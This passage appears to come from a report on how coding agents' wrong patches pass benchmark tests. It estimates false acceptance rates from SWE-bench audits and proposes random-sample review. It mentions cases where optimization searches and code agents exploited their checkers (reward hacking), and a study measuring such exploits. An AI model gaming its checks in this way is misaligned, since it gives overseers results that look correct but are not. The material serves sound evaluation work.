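The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests a further benefit that benchmark scores don't capture. The 68 patches that failed when the researchers ran all the tests had broken something covered by test files that weren't part of the developers' fix. The agent generally had access to those files, so a filter that ran them could have removed many of these patches. But SWE-bench counts such patches as correct, so rejecting them wouldn't raise the score and could even lower it.

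With the shop's four patches, the procedure would still choose patch 2, because neither checker covers fixed-amount codes. The filter can also reject every correct patch if an old test expects the faulty behavior that the issue asks the agent to change. When the filter removes all the patches for an issue, a team that uses this procedure should therefore look at the issue instead of drawing more patches.

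### Estimating how often wrong work gets through

The share of accepted patches that are wrong differs from the false acceptance rate, F, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. The audit by Wang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both. On average, the three agents' patches passed the tests on 58.5 percent of issues, and an estimated 11 percent of those patches were wrong, so wrong patches passed on about 6.4 percent of all issues. If every patch that failed was also wrong, 47.9 percent of all patches were wrong and F was about 13 percent. If the tests rejected some correct patches, as OpenAI's audit indicates, fewer patches were wrong and F was higher.

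This matters because the audit included at most one passing patch per agent and issue. If an agent retried the issues it had failed, a larger share of its accepted patches would probably be wrong, as with the shop's 100 bugs. For example, if only 10 percent of its new patches were correct and F were 13 percent, more than half of the newly accepted patches would be wrong.

An audit's percentage applies only to the kind of work it sampled. The 59.4 percent in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified applies to issues that a model often failed, and the 16 percent in *UTBoost* (92 of 584 patches) applies to issues whose tests the researchers had already found inadequate. Neither figure is a rate for all issues or all patches. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11 percent is the closest to a general rate for accepted patches, but it covers only three agents from around 2024, working on well-known Python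 projects.

Case reports are even harder to turn into rates. Sakana's statement mentions "a number of cases", but not how many kernels the system tried. For AlphaEvolve, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives the number of problems as 67, but each search scores many candidates, so that number is not enough to calculate how often a candidate exploited the checker. Such reports can prove that a particular fault exists and that a search can find it, and they can show which repair stopped a particular exploit.

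Published cases also overrepresent exploits with large effects. Sakana's kernels and Poolside's model attracted attention because their results were surprisingly good. If an exploit had made a kernel 5 percent faster, or raised a benchmark score by one point, probably nobody would have investigated. On the other hand, companies and newsletters have little reason to write about searches in which nothing went wrong, so published cases can't show how common exploits are.

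Researchers can measure the rate of exploits by deciding in advance which runs to examine. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of runs by three models that optimize code for graphics chips and other algorithms. The agents improve their code against a measure that takes little compute, and the researchers grade the results on held-out realistic tasks. An exploit then appears as a gain on the agents' measure without a matching gain on the realistic tasks, even if the result doesn't look suspicious.

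A team can apply the same principle to its own agent by reviewing a random sample of accepted work. The sample has to be fairly large to rule out a low error rate. If the team carefully reviews 50 randomly chosen patches and finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong patches could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To be equally confident that the share is below 1 percent, the team would have to review about 300 patches without finding a mistake.
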